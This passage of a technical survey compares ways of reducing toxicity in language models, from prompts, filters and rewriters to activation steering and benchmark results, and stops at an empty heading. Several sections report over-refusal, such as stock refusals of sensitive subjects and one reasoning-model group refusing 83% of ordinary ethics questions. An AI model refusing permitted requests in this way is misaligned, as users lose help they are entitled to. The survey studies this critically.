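Someone who downloads a model's weights has every level of access. They can compute gradients, change activations, write their own loss and inspect what training did to each layer. They can also keep the detoxified version for as long as they like, which OpenAI's customers can't do with a tuned GPT-4.1. But they are responsible for the hardware and any safeguards that a commercial provider would otherwise supply.

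The minimum hardware cost depends on how much memory the model needs. At the usual precision, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 GB to run, plus some memory for the text being processed. That fits on a good consumer graphics card. A 70-billion-weight model needs 140 GB, which takes at least two 80 GB data-centre GPUs. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 reduces these figures to about 3.5 GB and 35 GB, usually with a small loss of quality.

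Training all the weights takes much more memory. A standard setup keeps about 16 bytes for each weight, because it stores the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimiser uses. For 7 billion weights, this is 112 GB before counting activations. Training adapters needs the original 14 GB for the weights, plus memory for activations and a comparatively small amount for the adapters, so it can fit on a single GPU. PPLM and soft prompts have similar requirements to adapter training, since they also run a backward pass without storing gradients for most of the weights.

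The computing for a small model costs little. If an 80 GB GPU rents for $3 an hour, the 100 GPU-hours that Quark used would cost $300, and the fastest version of IF-Guide's token search, which takes 7.5 hours for a billion tokens, would cost about $23. Running the finished model can cost more than training it. Renting one GPU all month at that rate costs about $2,160, whether or not anyone uses it. If an API charged $1 per million tokens, the developer would need to process about 72 million tokens a day before the GPU became cheaper, assuming the GPU could handle that many. A small business with occasional requests would therefore pay much more to run a model whose gradients it can compute than to use an API.

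Developers who rent a training service for an open-weight model don't have to manage GPUs, but they can use only the losses the service supports. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1 and offers LoRA and also full fine-tuning, which isn't available in its Gemini tuning. To use REPO or another unsupported method, developers can download the original weights and run the training elsewhere.

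## Reducing toxicity without gradients

Developers who can't train a model can still make its output less toxic. The methods below need no gradients from the main model, though many rely on a helper model trained with gradients, such as a classifier or a second language model. The helper is often much smaller than the main model, and the developer can own it even when the main model belongs to someone else.

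### Instructions

An instruction to reply politely adds a few tokens to the prompt and can be used through any interface. It works mainly because instruction tuning has made models more likely to give replies that fit a request.

Older models without this tuning were harder to instruct. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, chose not to ask models directly for harmless text, partly because models at the time often misread negation. An opening such as "the following text does not contain a threat" could therefore make a threat more likely. Current chat models follow instructions much better, which was OpenAI's main argument for closing its fine-tuning service.

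Other text in the prompt, such as a user's request to ignore an instruction or a long abusive quotation, can still weaken the instruction's effect, and no parameter sets how strongly the instruction counts. Excessive caution is another common failure. Klein and Nabi (2024), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, object that models often avoid sensitive subjects with a stock refusal, which removes the useful answer along with the toxicity.

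### Sampling several answers and filtering them

A developer can also generate an answer, score it with a toxicity classifier, and try again if the score is too high. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are toxic, and that the classifier misses 10% of the toxic answers and wrongly rejects 5% of the clean ones. Of every 100 answers, 2 toxic and 76 clean ones pass, so the toxic share of what users receive is

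$$\frac{0.20\times 0.10}{0.20\times 0.10+0.80\times 0.95}=\frac{0.02}{0.78}\approx 2.6\%$$

The program rejects 22 of every 100 answers, so it generates an average of 1.28 answers for each one it delivers. The result depends heavily on how toxic the original model was.

| Toxic before filtering | Toxic after filtering | Answers generated per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.06 |
| 20% | 2.6% | 1.28 |
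| 90% | 49% | 5.4 |

The last row shows how filtering typically fails. If a prompt nearly always leads to abuse, the model produces few clean answers, and about half of the answers that pass the filter are abusive ones the classifier missed. Schick and colleagues make the same objection to discarding bad answers. A program should therefore stop after a few attempts and return a fixed reply.

The calculation also assumes that the classifier's misses are random, but a classifier that recognises slurs and not stereotypes will pass the same stereotype every time. Generating 50 answers and keeping the one with the lowest score doesn't solve this, since that answer may contain an insult the classifier can't detect. Filtering also delays the reply, because the program has to check the text before showing it.

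A language model can act as its own classifier. Schick and colleagues showed models a text, asked whether it contained, for example, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Across six kinds of offensive language, the largest T5 model agreed with Perspective API on 87.3% of texts and GPT-2 XL on 72.7%, while the smallest GPT-2 did no better than guessing. Agreement would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the test included only the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring texts for each kind, and borderline texts are harder to judge.

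### Rewriting by a second model

Filtering discards whatever was useful in a toxic answer. A second model can instead rewrite the answer, and it needs only the text. Klein and Nabi tested this by having Mistral 7B continue toxic statements about minority groups. A classifier marked 33.1% of the continuations as toxic. That share fell to 24.1% after an ordinary instruction-tuned Mistral rewrote them, and to 9.9% after a version trained for the task did.

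To train the rewriter, they had an uncensored model paraphrase harmless sentences both politely and abusively. The loss compares the perplexity $\phi(x)$ of each paraphrase with $c$, the average perplexity of the polite ones:

$$s(x)=e^{-|\phi(x)-c|},\qquad J=\frac{\sum_{\text{polite}} s(x)}{\sum_{\text{polite}} s(x)+\alpha\sum_{\text{toxic}} s(x)}$$

Training maximises $\log J$. With $\alpha = 1$, one polite paraphrase at a perplexity of 5 and one toxic paraphrase at 6, $J$ is 0.73. Raising the toxic paraphrase's perplexity to 9 increases $J$ to 0.98. (The published formula also includes a temperature, but it multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally and so cancels out.)

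Training requires both polite and toxic paraphrases. When Klein and Nabi trained Mistral 7B only to make polite paraphrases more likely, it repeated more of the toxic prompts, and the toxic share of its own continuations rose to 65.1%. When they trained it only to make toxic paraphrases less likely, the share fell to zero because the model wrote strings of single characters. Training with the full loss took about an hour and a half on one modest GPU.

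The trained rewriter also worked on text from other models, though unevenly. It lowered the toxic share of Llama 2 7B's text from 76.9% to 23.2%. For OPT 6.7B, only 4.3% of the rewritten text was toxic, but its similarity to the prompt was 0.29, a level Klein and Nabi associate with text that no longer follows the prompt. They didn't report how similar each rewrite was to the answer it replaced, which would have been a better test of whether the rewriter preserved the meaning.

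In *From Chaos to Cure*, Shang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a rewriter with only a billion parameters to produce a cleaned prompt first and then an answer that fits it. Their training data pairs toxic prompts and answers with cleaned versions. To make these, they locate the offensive words with a classifier, ask ChatGPT to replace only those words, and let the main model continue from the cleaned prompt. About a fifth of the rewriter's training is copying text unchanged, so that it doesn't rewrite answers that were already acceptable. They also applied it to GPT-3, a closed model, and expected maximum toxicity on their broader set of prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.172.

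The main danger of rewriting is that it can change the meaning. Klein and Nabi give the example of turning "She acts like a moron" into "I don't like her behavior". That change improves a chatbot's own reply, but it would falsify a quotation in a news summary or a witness statement. A developer whose users need accurate quotations would do better to filter and show a warning.

### Self-debiasing

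A developer who can see next-token probabilities can act before a toxic word appears. Schick and colleagues' self-debiasing does this without a helper model. It runs the language model once on the ordinary text and once with an announcement in front, such as "The following text contains a threat", and treats words that become more probable after the announcement as suspect. This avoids the problem with negation, because the model only has to respond to a plain description of the unwanted text.

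Let $\Delta$ be a word's ordinary probability minus its probability after the announcement. The method multiplies the ordinary probability by

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \Delta\ge 0\\ e^{\lambda\Delta} & \text{if } \Delta<0\end{cases}$$

and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the announcement raises a word's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, $\Delta$ is −0.2. With $\lambda = 10$, the factor is 0.135, which lowers the word's probability to 0.0135 before rescaling. To suppress several kinds of toxicity at once, the program makes one announcement for each and uses the lowest $\Delta$, at the cost of an extra pass per announcement.

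The formula uses the difference between the probabilities, not their ratio, so it has little effect on rare words. A slur whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has become ten times as likely, but it keeps 91% of its ordinary probability with $\lambda = 10$ and 41% with $\lambda = 100$. Setting $\lambda = 100$ raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.5 to 21.4, although human raters found the continuations slightly more fluent than untreated ones.

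Self-debiasing fails when announcing the unwanted behavior doesn't change the model's predictions. One of the test prompts quoted a threat from a police report, and GPT-2 XL continued with the same repeated death threats whether or not Schick and colleagues applied the method at $\lambda = 10$. The quotation had probably made further threats so likely that announcing one couldn't raise their probability.

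### GeDi and DExperts

*GeDi* (2020) uses a helper model whose predictions depend on a label, toxic or non-toxic, placed before the text. Running the helper with each label gives two probabilities for every possible next token, and Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the text would be non-toxic with that token added. For example, if both labels fit the text so far equally well, and the helper gives a token a probability of 0.06 with the toxic label and 0.02 with the non-toxic label, the probability that the text would be non-toxic is $0.02/(0.02+0.06) = 0.25$. *GeDi* then multiplies the main model's probability for the token by a power of this number.

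Scoring the whole vocabulary takes only two passes through the helper, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to be run once for each candidate token. The helper is trained with a classification loss as well as the usual next-token loss, because models trained only to generate text tend to be worse classifiers.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two helpers and don't convert their predictions into a classification. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned another, the anti-expert, on 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. With $z$ for the main model's logits, $z^+$ for the expert's and $z^-$ for the anti-expert's, the new probabilities are

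$$\tilde p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(z+\alpha\,(z^+-z^-)\big)$$

Suppose the main model gives a toxic token a logit of 2 and a harmless token a logit of 1, so the toxic token has a probability of 0.731. The expert's logit minus the anti-expert's is −1.5 for the toxic token and +0.5 for the harmless one. At a strength of $\alpha = 2$, which Liu and colleagues used, the logits become $2-3=-1$ and $1+1=2$, and the toxic token's probability falls to 0.047.

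The method can also respond to words that are harmless by themselves. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The anti-expert favours "her", which leads towards an assault, over "his". A list of banned words couldn't distinguish between the two because neither is offensive.

The expert's main contribution is to cancel the anti-expert's style. Both models produce text that resembles online comments, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they have in common. When Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with the main model, the perplexity of the output rose from 32.4 to 52.0, probably because the subtraction then pushed the text away from the style of comments as well as from toxicity. Generating text with the expert alone barely reduced toxicity.

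DExperts shows that a helper may need little training. A helper fine-tuned on about 650 toxic comments for three minutes on one GPU reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did. Helpers can also be smaller than the main model. The smallest GPT-2 steered GPT-2 Large as effectively as helpers as large as the main model did, though the text was less fluent.

Niu and colleagues found instead that DetoxiGen worked worse the more the helper and the main model differed in size. The different designs of DetoxiGen and DExperts may explain the disagreement. DetoxiGen subtracts the toxic helper's predictions directly from the main model's, so any difference in ability affects the result. The two helpers in DExperts are the same size, so much of what a small model gets wrong cancels out.

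Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's interface, which at the time returned the 100 highest log-probabilities. This worked because GPT-3 and GPT-2 divided text into the same tokens. If the vocabularies differed, a developer would have to restrict the adjustment to tokens that both models share. Steering through an interface is also slow, because the program has to choose each token and send it back before requesting probabilities for the next one.

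Changing the subject is a typical failure of both methods. In Shang and colleagues' test, the similarity between GPT-2 XL's continuations and their prompts fell from 0.506 to 0.402 with GeDi and to 0.418 with DExperts. Moving away from an abusive prompt is partly the aim, but a helper model trained only on toxic and non-toxic comments doesn't measure whether a safer word still fits the discussion. Making the adjustment stronger usually makes the text worse. In Niu and colleagues' test of DetoxiGen on GPT-2 Large, raising the strength from 5 to 9 barely changed toxicity but raised perplexity from 26.7 to 29.6.

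### Rewards for unfinished text

Reward-augmented decoding, which Deng and Raffel proposed in 2023, uses a small reward model trained to score unfinished text. The reward model scores the text followed by each of the most probable next tokens, and the program adds each token's reward, multiplied by a strength $\beta$, to its logit. With the logits of 2 and 1 from the DExperts example, rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, and $\beta = 5$, the new logits are 2.5 and 5.5, which again give the toxic token a probability of 0.047.

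The reward model reads from left to right and stores its earlier calculations, so it has to process only the new token, but it must do this separately for every candidate. It also has to score sentences before they are complete, which can lead to errors. In "Nobody should call a colleague an idiot", the word "idiot" may lower the reward even though the sentence condemns the insult.

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko et al., 2024) introduces SASA, which needs no separate reward model. SASA fits a linear classifier to the language model's internal vectors for toxic and harmless text. During generation, it raises the probability of tokens that keep the text on the harmless side of the classifier's boundary. Although SASA changes only the token probabilities, it needs access to the internal vectors as well as the logits. Its likely weakness is that the classifier may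 misclassify toxic text unlike the examples used to fit it.

### A small model blended into the last layer

Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, also act just before the logits. They trained a helper with three layers on 262,000 safety examples and blended its last internal vector $h_T$ with the main model's, $h_B$:

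$$h=\alpha A h_T+(1-\alpha)h_B$$

The matrix $A$ translates between the two models' internal representations. Tian and colleagues trained it on tokens that both models share, so that each token's translated vector is closer to the main model's vector for that token than to the main model's vectors for other tokens. They set $\alpha$ to 0.1.

The last layer is linear, apart from a rescaling that many models apply first, so this blend is roughly nine tenths of the main model's logits plus one tenth of the helper's. With main logits of 2 and 1 and helper logits of 0 and 1, the toxic token's probability falls only from 0.731 to 0.690. The measured effect was small too. On a 100-point scale, toxicity fell from 41.59 to 41.07 for an uncensored Llama 2, from 41.87 to 38.59 for a version trained on financial text, and by 0.01 for a medical version.

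Tian and colleagues' examples don't support their argument that the text improved more than the scores indicate. The treated model continued two unrelated prompts with the same words, "up the upcoming re-election". The phrase makes no sense in the second prompt, which is about a man insulting someone. Blending in a helper this small may replace an insult with a phrase that doesn't fit the context.

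### Steering the activations

The three steering methods below all shift the activations of attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer that collect information from earlier tokens. They differ mainly in how they find the direction of the shift.

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, find a new direction for every token. Their method runs the model on the text twice, once with an opening that announces toxic text and once with one that announces polite text. For each attention head, it subtracts the polite version's output vector from the toxic version's. It then runs the model on the original text and subtracts this difference from the head's output.

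In a simplified two-dimensional example, a head's output is (3, 4) and the difference is (1, 0). Subtracting gives (2, 4), and restoring the original length gives about (2.2, 4.5). The full method subtracts more in heads where the two openings differ more, and it restores the length across all the heads in a layer together. Most of the effect on GPT-2 Large came from the upper half of the network.

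Toxification reversal needs no trained helper, but Leong and colleagues note that it can suppress only the kinds of toxicity that the opening evokes. If the model doesn't connect a coded insult with the word "toxic", the difference between the two runs won't reflect that insult, and the method won't suppress it.

*DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calculates the direction once and reuses it. It has the main model write 10,000 texts, keeps the 500 most toxic, and has GPT-4 rephrase each one politely. It discards pairs whose versions differ too much in probability, because they may differ more in fluency than in toxicity. For each head, the direction $z$ is the average activation on the polite versions minus the average on the toxic ones.

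Averaging removes much of what is specific to one pair. If the activations in one pair differ by (−2, 1) and those in another by (−2, −1), the average is (−2, 0). The component they share remains, and the component that depends on the subject cancels out. During generation, DeStein changes a head's output $h$ to

$$\hat h=h+\alpha_{\text{probe}}\,\alpha\,z$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall strength, and $\alpha_{\text{probe}}$ is the accuracy of a linear classifier at telling toxic from polite text using that head alone. This weighting is weak, because a head with no information about toxicity would give an accuracy of about 0.5 and so still get half as large a push as a perfect one. Removing the weights hardly changed the results in Li, Jiang and colleagues' own test.

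DeStein is fast because it uses a fixed direction. With DeStein, GPT-2 Large took 14% longer than usual to generate text, compared with 73% longer with toxification reversal and 246% with DExperts. DeStein's effect on fluency is less certain. Li, Jiang and colleagues report that on Llama 2 7B, toxification reversal raised the perplexity of the output from 17.7 to 84.0, while DeStein raised it only to 29.2. Shang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same model and found perplexities of 47.5 and 49.9. DeStein's large advantage in the first test may therefore reflect how the researchers tuned toxification reversal.

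### Choosing which heads to steer

Steering every head disturbs some that have little to do with toxicity, so *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers only selected heads. It selects them by estimating the probability that the text would be toxic with a feature of the head's output present and non-toxic with it absent. The usual approach is to choose the heads whose activations best predict toxicity, but such a head can reflect an insult in the prompt without helping to produce another.

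The estimate comes from recorded activations. A linear model relates each head's output to toxicity and corrects for factors that affect many heads at once, such as the topic. The correction is also an estimate, and Wang, Chen and colleagues say they don't claim to have fully identified cause and effect. For the selected heads, the direction is again the average activation on non-toxic text minus the average on toxic text. The program multiplies this direction by a chosen strength and by the spread of the head's activations.

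Another variant calculates a separate direction for each prompt from the most similar training pairs. On Llama 3 8B, its toxicity score was 0.173, compared with 0.183 for a fixed direction, but its perplexity was higher, at 14.8 instead of 13.0. It also has to search the training pairs for every new prompt.

Too much steering destroys the text, and the point where this happens is hard to predict. The table gives results for Mistral 7B on sentences from ParaDetox. Another language model rated fluency, giving higher scores to more fluent text.

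| Heads steered | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.248 | 10.5 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.306 | 9.4 | 1.82 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

At a strength of 5, steering ten heads had almost no effect. Steering 18 made the output nearly unreadable, so the low toxicity score in the last row is not evidence that the steering worked. Steering the top five heads also worked better than steering the top ten, which is odd because the extra heads should also contribute to toxicity if the ranking is right.

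Human ratings only weakly support CausalDetox's way of choosing heads. Two people rated 60 outputs of Llama 3 8B under each condition. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with heads chosen by predictive accuracy, and 0.184 with CausalDetox. The difference between the two selection methods is equivalent to about one output in 60. Developers would probably gain more from testing several steering strengths on their own prompts and reading the results than from a better ranking of heads.

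## How the methods compare in tests

Most of the results so far come from separate experiments, each with its own prompts, classifier and number of continuations, so a method that halves toxicity in one paper isn't necessarily better than one that cuts it by a third in another. A few tests compare several methods under the same conditions, which is much fairer, but each leaves out some of the main methods.

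### GPT-2 in 2020

Gehman and colleagues ran the first broad comparison. They tested PPLM, toxicity tags and training on clean text, along with two simple changes to how GPT-2 picks its next token. A word filter gives zero probability to every word on a list of profanities and slurs. Vocabulary shifting learns each token's association with toxic and non-toxic text, and adds a multiple of it to the token's logit at every step. The table gives the toxicity probability.

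| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Toxicity tags | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Word filter | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Training on clean text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The word filter did little, so GPT-2 evidently could produce plenty of offensive text without the listed words. Vocabulary shifting did slightly better on prompts, but it treats a token the same way in every context. PPLM and training on clean text did clearly better than the other methods. Training with toxicity tags also changes the weights by gradient, but it achieved no more than the word filter, so changing the weights this way wasn't enough by itself. Still, 327 prompts led every model in the study, treated or not, to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score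 of about 0.9 or higher.

The test doesn't settle whether PPLM or training on clean text was better, because PPLM had fewer chances per prompt to write something toxic. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2, so the full test of 100,000 prompts with 25 continuations each would have taken one machine more than a year. Gehman and colleagues therefore gave PPLM only 10,000 prompts and ten continuations of each. If every prompt carried the same risk, PPLM's toxicity probability of 17% over ten continuations would become 37% over 25 ($1 - 0.83^{2.5}$). If a few prompts carried nearly all the risk, it would stay close to 17%. The 23% for training on clean text lies between these two estimates.

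### GPT-2 Large in 2026

Saglam and Kalogerias compared TIDE with six earlier methods that don't change the model's weights. They used the 1,199 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that are most likely to provoke toxic text, and generated three continuations of each at a temperature of 0.1. They reran every method and rescored all the output, so changes to Perspective API between papers don't affect the comparison. They measured the output's perplexity with GPT-2 XL. In the table, maximum toxicity is the score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged over all prompts, and the toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

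| Method | Maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| SASA, strength 100 | 0.579 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| Toxification reversal | 0.334 | 0.321 | 6.63 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, strength 50 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, strength 100 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
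| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

The methods' ranking depends partly on the strength at which each is applied. Raising the strength of reward-augmented decoding from 10 to 500 lowered maximum toxicity from 0.419 to 0.062 but raised perplexity from 4.39 to 35.79. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) raises the same problem for steering methods and compares them by the whole curve of toxicity against quality. DeStein and GeDi have only one setting each in this test, so either might compare better at a lower strength.

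TIDE looks best when the methods have similar perplexity. At a perplexity of about 5.5, its maximum toxicity was 0.156, compared with 0.209 for reward-augmented decoding. But unlike the other methods, TIDE uses Perspective API scores to guide its search, and the test used the same API to measure toxicity. TIDE also stops searching at a score of 0.5, the threshold used to calculate the toxic rate, so its rate of 0.003 mostly reflects how often the search succeeds within ten steps.

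To check this, Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same continuations with Detoxify, which TIDE had not used. They compared TIDE with reward-augmented decoding at the strength that gave the most similar perplexity. The table gives maximum toxicity.

| Model | Perspective: TIDE | Perspective: reward-augmented | Detoxify: TIDE | Detoxify: reward-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
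| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |

On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's lead shrinks from 25% to 6% with the second classifier, which suggests that much of it came from access to the first classifier's scores. On Llama, TIDE hardly led even with the first classifier. On Gemma and Qwen, it keeps a clear lead, so the method does more than exploit one classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias didn't report the toxic rate, the measure on which TIDE's lead had been largest, under Detoxify.

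The low temperature hurts SASA in particular. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 divides every logit by 0.1, so logits of 2 and 1 become 20 and 10, and the probability of the first token rises from 0.731 to 0.99995. If the first token is toxic and a method lowers its logit by 3 after this division, its probability falls to 0.12 at a temperature of 1 but only to 0.999 at 0.1.

In a second test, at a temperature of 1 and with 25 continuations per prompt, SASA reduced GPT-2 Large's toxic rate from 0.991 to 0.443. It reduced Qwen3 4B's rate only from 0.637 to 0.595, so temperature can't fully explain SASA's small effect at a temperature of 0.1. DExperts also had surprisingly little effect at 0.1, given its good results in earlier experiments, but the second test didn't include it.

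Saglam and Kalogerias limited the comparison to methods that work without retraining the model, so it doesn't include or rank DPO, Quark or training on clean text. Readers can't add results for these methods from other papers because the test conditions differ. For example, Quark's toxicity probability of 0.035 on GPT-2 Large comes from non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each.

The choice of method also matters less on ordinary prompts. On BOLD, 1.4% of prompts led untreated GPT-2 Large to generate toxic text. Reward-augmented decoding at its lowest strength cut this to 0.3% with no loss of fluency.

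### Paying once or paying for every answer

Training takes a lot of computation up front but adds almost none when the model answers. Decoding control, steering and TIDE add computation to every answer. At the speeds Gehman and colleagues measured, a service producing a million short texts a day would need three machines for ordinary GPT-2 and about 162 for PPLM.

Newer methods are much faster than PPLM. Saglam and Kalogerias measured the following times per prompt, in seconds, on the 1,199 difficult prompts.

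| Model | TIDE, average | TIDE, median | Reward-augmented decoding, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 4.42 | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.54 | 2.25 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.99 | 3.25 | 1.00 |

TIDE reportedly takes no more than nine seconds per prompt, but nine seconds is the average for Llama. Since half of the prompts took 3.25 seconds or less, some must have taken far longer than nine. Users would notice those delays more than the average.

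Quark is a useful comparison because it also used GPT-2 Large. Its training took 100 GPU-hours, or 360,000 seconds. TIDE would use that much time after about 81,000 difficult prompts, and reward-augmented decoding after at least 590,000. These figures are rough, since the experiments ran on different hardware and TIDE is faster on easy prompts. They still suggest that a busy service should train its model if it can, and that a developer with a few thousand requests a month has little reason to.

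A developer has to repeat the training whenever the base model changes, but can often reuse a decoding reward model with the next one. A method applied while the model generates an answer can also be limited to requests that look risky, whereas training affects the model's answers to every request.

### Newer models without instruction tuning

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, compared a wider range of methods, including an instruction, a filter and two kinds of fine-tuning, on the same models. They tested six base models on the same 1,199 difficult prompts and about 1,500 others, and scored the first ten tokens of each continuation with Detoxify.

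GLOSS, the paper's own method, edits the weights in much the same way as DeTox (listed below as ProFS). Both start with the directions that separate toxic from non-toxic sentences at each layer. GLOSS keeps the directions that most strongly promote words on a list of profanities, combines them into a single set, and removes that set from every layer it edits. Removing random directions instead left toxicity unchanged, so the choice of directions matters.

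The next table gives average toxicity on the 1,199 prompts and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Method | Toxicity: Qwen3 8B | Toxicity: Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity: Qwen3 8B | Perplexity: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.452 | 0.427 | 10.60 | 9.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.415 | 0.368 | 10.73 | 10.88 |
| DPO | 0.392 | 0.275 | 11.28 | 10.71 |
| Safety instruction | 0.343 | 0.359 | 10.62 | 9.72 |
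| SafeDecoding | 0.339 | 0.322 | 14.95 | 13.52 |
| ProFS | 0.317 | 0.296 | 12.47 | 11.59 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 0.245 | 11.38 | 11.16 |
| Self-check filter | 0.243 | 0.248 | 10.62 | 9.71 |

The self-check filter did about as well as GLOSS and better than DPO, without changing the model. The model checks its own continuation, tries again up to three times if the continuation seems harmful, and then refuses to answer. But the comparison doesn't report refusals, and a filter that refuses often will have a low toxicity score. This is a concern for Llama 3.1 8B, because Zhang, Jiang and Zou found that this untuned model often mistakes harmless statements for toxic ones. The filter's unchanged perplexity doesn't ease this concern, because the filter isn't used when the model predicts Wikipedia text.

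DPO could probably do better than it did in this test. Duan and colleagues trained it on 2,000 pairs with default settings, while the multilingual experiments used more than 24,000 pairs. For GLOSS and ProFS, they chose the number of directions and the range of layers separately for each model. The test is therefore good evidence that a weight edit can compete with fine-tuning on little data, but weaker evidence about what fine-tuning can achieve with more. SafeDecoding's scores are also hard to interpret, because Duan and colleagues describe it as adjusting attention weights, while Saglam and Kalogerias class it among methods that change token probabilities.

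Tests of whether simple instructions reduce toxicity give conflicting results. In Duan and colleagues' test, a sentence asking for responsible behaviour lowered toxicity by 24% on Qwen3 8B, 16% on Llama 3.1 8B and 7% on Gemma 2 9B. *LinEAS* (2025), which compares steering with prompting and with PPO on four models, found that the request "Continue the text in a non-toxic way" didn't help and even raised toxicity. In the UniDetox experiments, a short safety instruction lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability from 0.41 to 0.39, while a long one raised it to 0.45. Lu and colleagues, who ran these experiments, suspect that a model without instruction tuning can't interpret such a request well, which seems right.

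Steering can reduce toxicity more than DPO in these tests, though sometimes only at strengths that make the text incoherent. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find features that respond to abusive words. Switching these features off lowered toxicity less than DPO did on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Subtracting a feature's direction at every token lowered it more than DPO at high strengths, and brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero. But a language model judged nearly all of GPT-2's output incoherent at those strengths, whereas Gemma's remained about as fluent as before. Goyal and colleagues tried each feature separately and reported the one that reduced toxicity most, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

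*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test that controls for how much steering each method applies. Every method uses the same direction and strength and may steer the same share of tokens, so the methods differ only in which tokens they choose. Two ways of choosing worked better than the others. One steers the tokens that point least towards the wanted behaviour. The other also considers how far the text has drifted over the last few tokens, and it was strongest when the methods could steer only a small share of tokens. This design makes it much clearer why one method beats another, but it has so far been used only for steering, on two base models.

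A method's results can also depend on which training baselines researchers compare it with. Coalson and colleagues, for example, compared IF-Guide with DPO and two filters for the training data, but not with a safety instruction. Shao and colleagues included prompting, but only to rewrite the training text.

### Instruction-tuned models

The main results of all these tests are for base models, but most people use instruction-tuned models. Apparently no test of instruction-tuned models compares fine-tuning, instructions, filtering and decoding control on the same prompts with the same classifier. The available studies each cover one or two of these methods.

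*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* measures how an instruction that forbids toxic content affects a model's output. It gives 1,200 toxic prompts to open instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, once with that instruction and once with a neutral one. It also tests reasoning models that other developers made by training these models further. The table gives average toxicity on a scale of 100.

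| Model group | Neutral instruction | Toxicity forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| Trained on a stronger reasoning model's output | 20.3 | 13.8 |
| Trained with rewards for good reasoning | 31.4 | 20.9 |
| Fine-tuned on worked reasoning examples | 41.9 | 40.9 |

The instruction lowered toxicity by a quarter to a third in the first three groups, but had almost no effect in the fourth. The fourth group also refused 83% of short, ordinary ethics questions, while the instruction-tuned models refused fewer than 1%. Training had probably damaged the fourth group's ability to follow instructions in general. A developer who relies on a safety instruction should therefore test it again after any further training, even training unrelated to toxicity.

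Zhang, Jiang and Zou's experiment with self-made DPO pairs allows a rough comparison between correcting a model's answers and training the model on the corrections. At most 0.02% of the rewritten text was toxic, whereas the trained models still wrote toxic continuations for 8% to 21.5% of new prompts. Checking and rewriting each answer looks far more effective than DPO here, but the 0.02% covers only rewritten text. The models checked a sentence only if it contained one of 50 warning expressions, so they would have left any other abuse unchanged.

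Instruction tuning itself lowers toxicity considerably. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu found that base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to repeat the tone of a toxic prompt, with toxicity probabilities sometimes above 98%. The instruction-tuned versions had probabilities that were in some cases more than 30% lower, but never zero. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports low average toxicity for most of the newer models it tested, along with a few extreme replies. It found no substantial difference between open-weight and closed models, so developers who want to use gradients don't have to accept a more toxic model to get access to its weights.

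### What developers report

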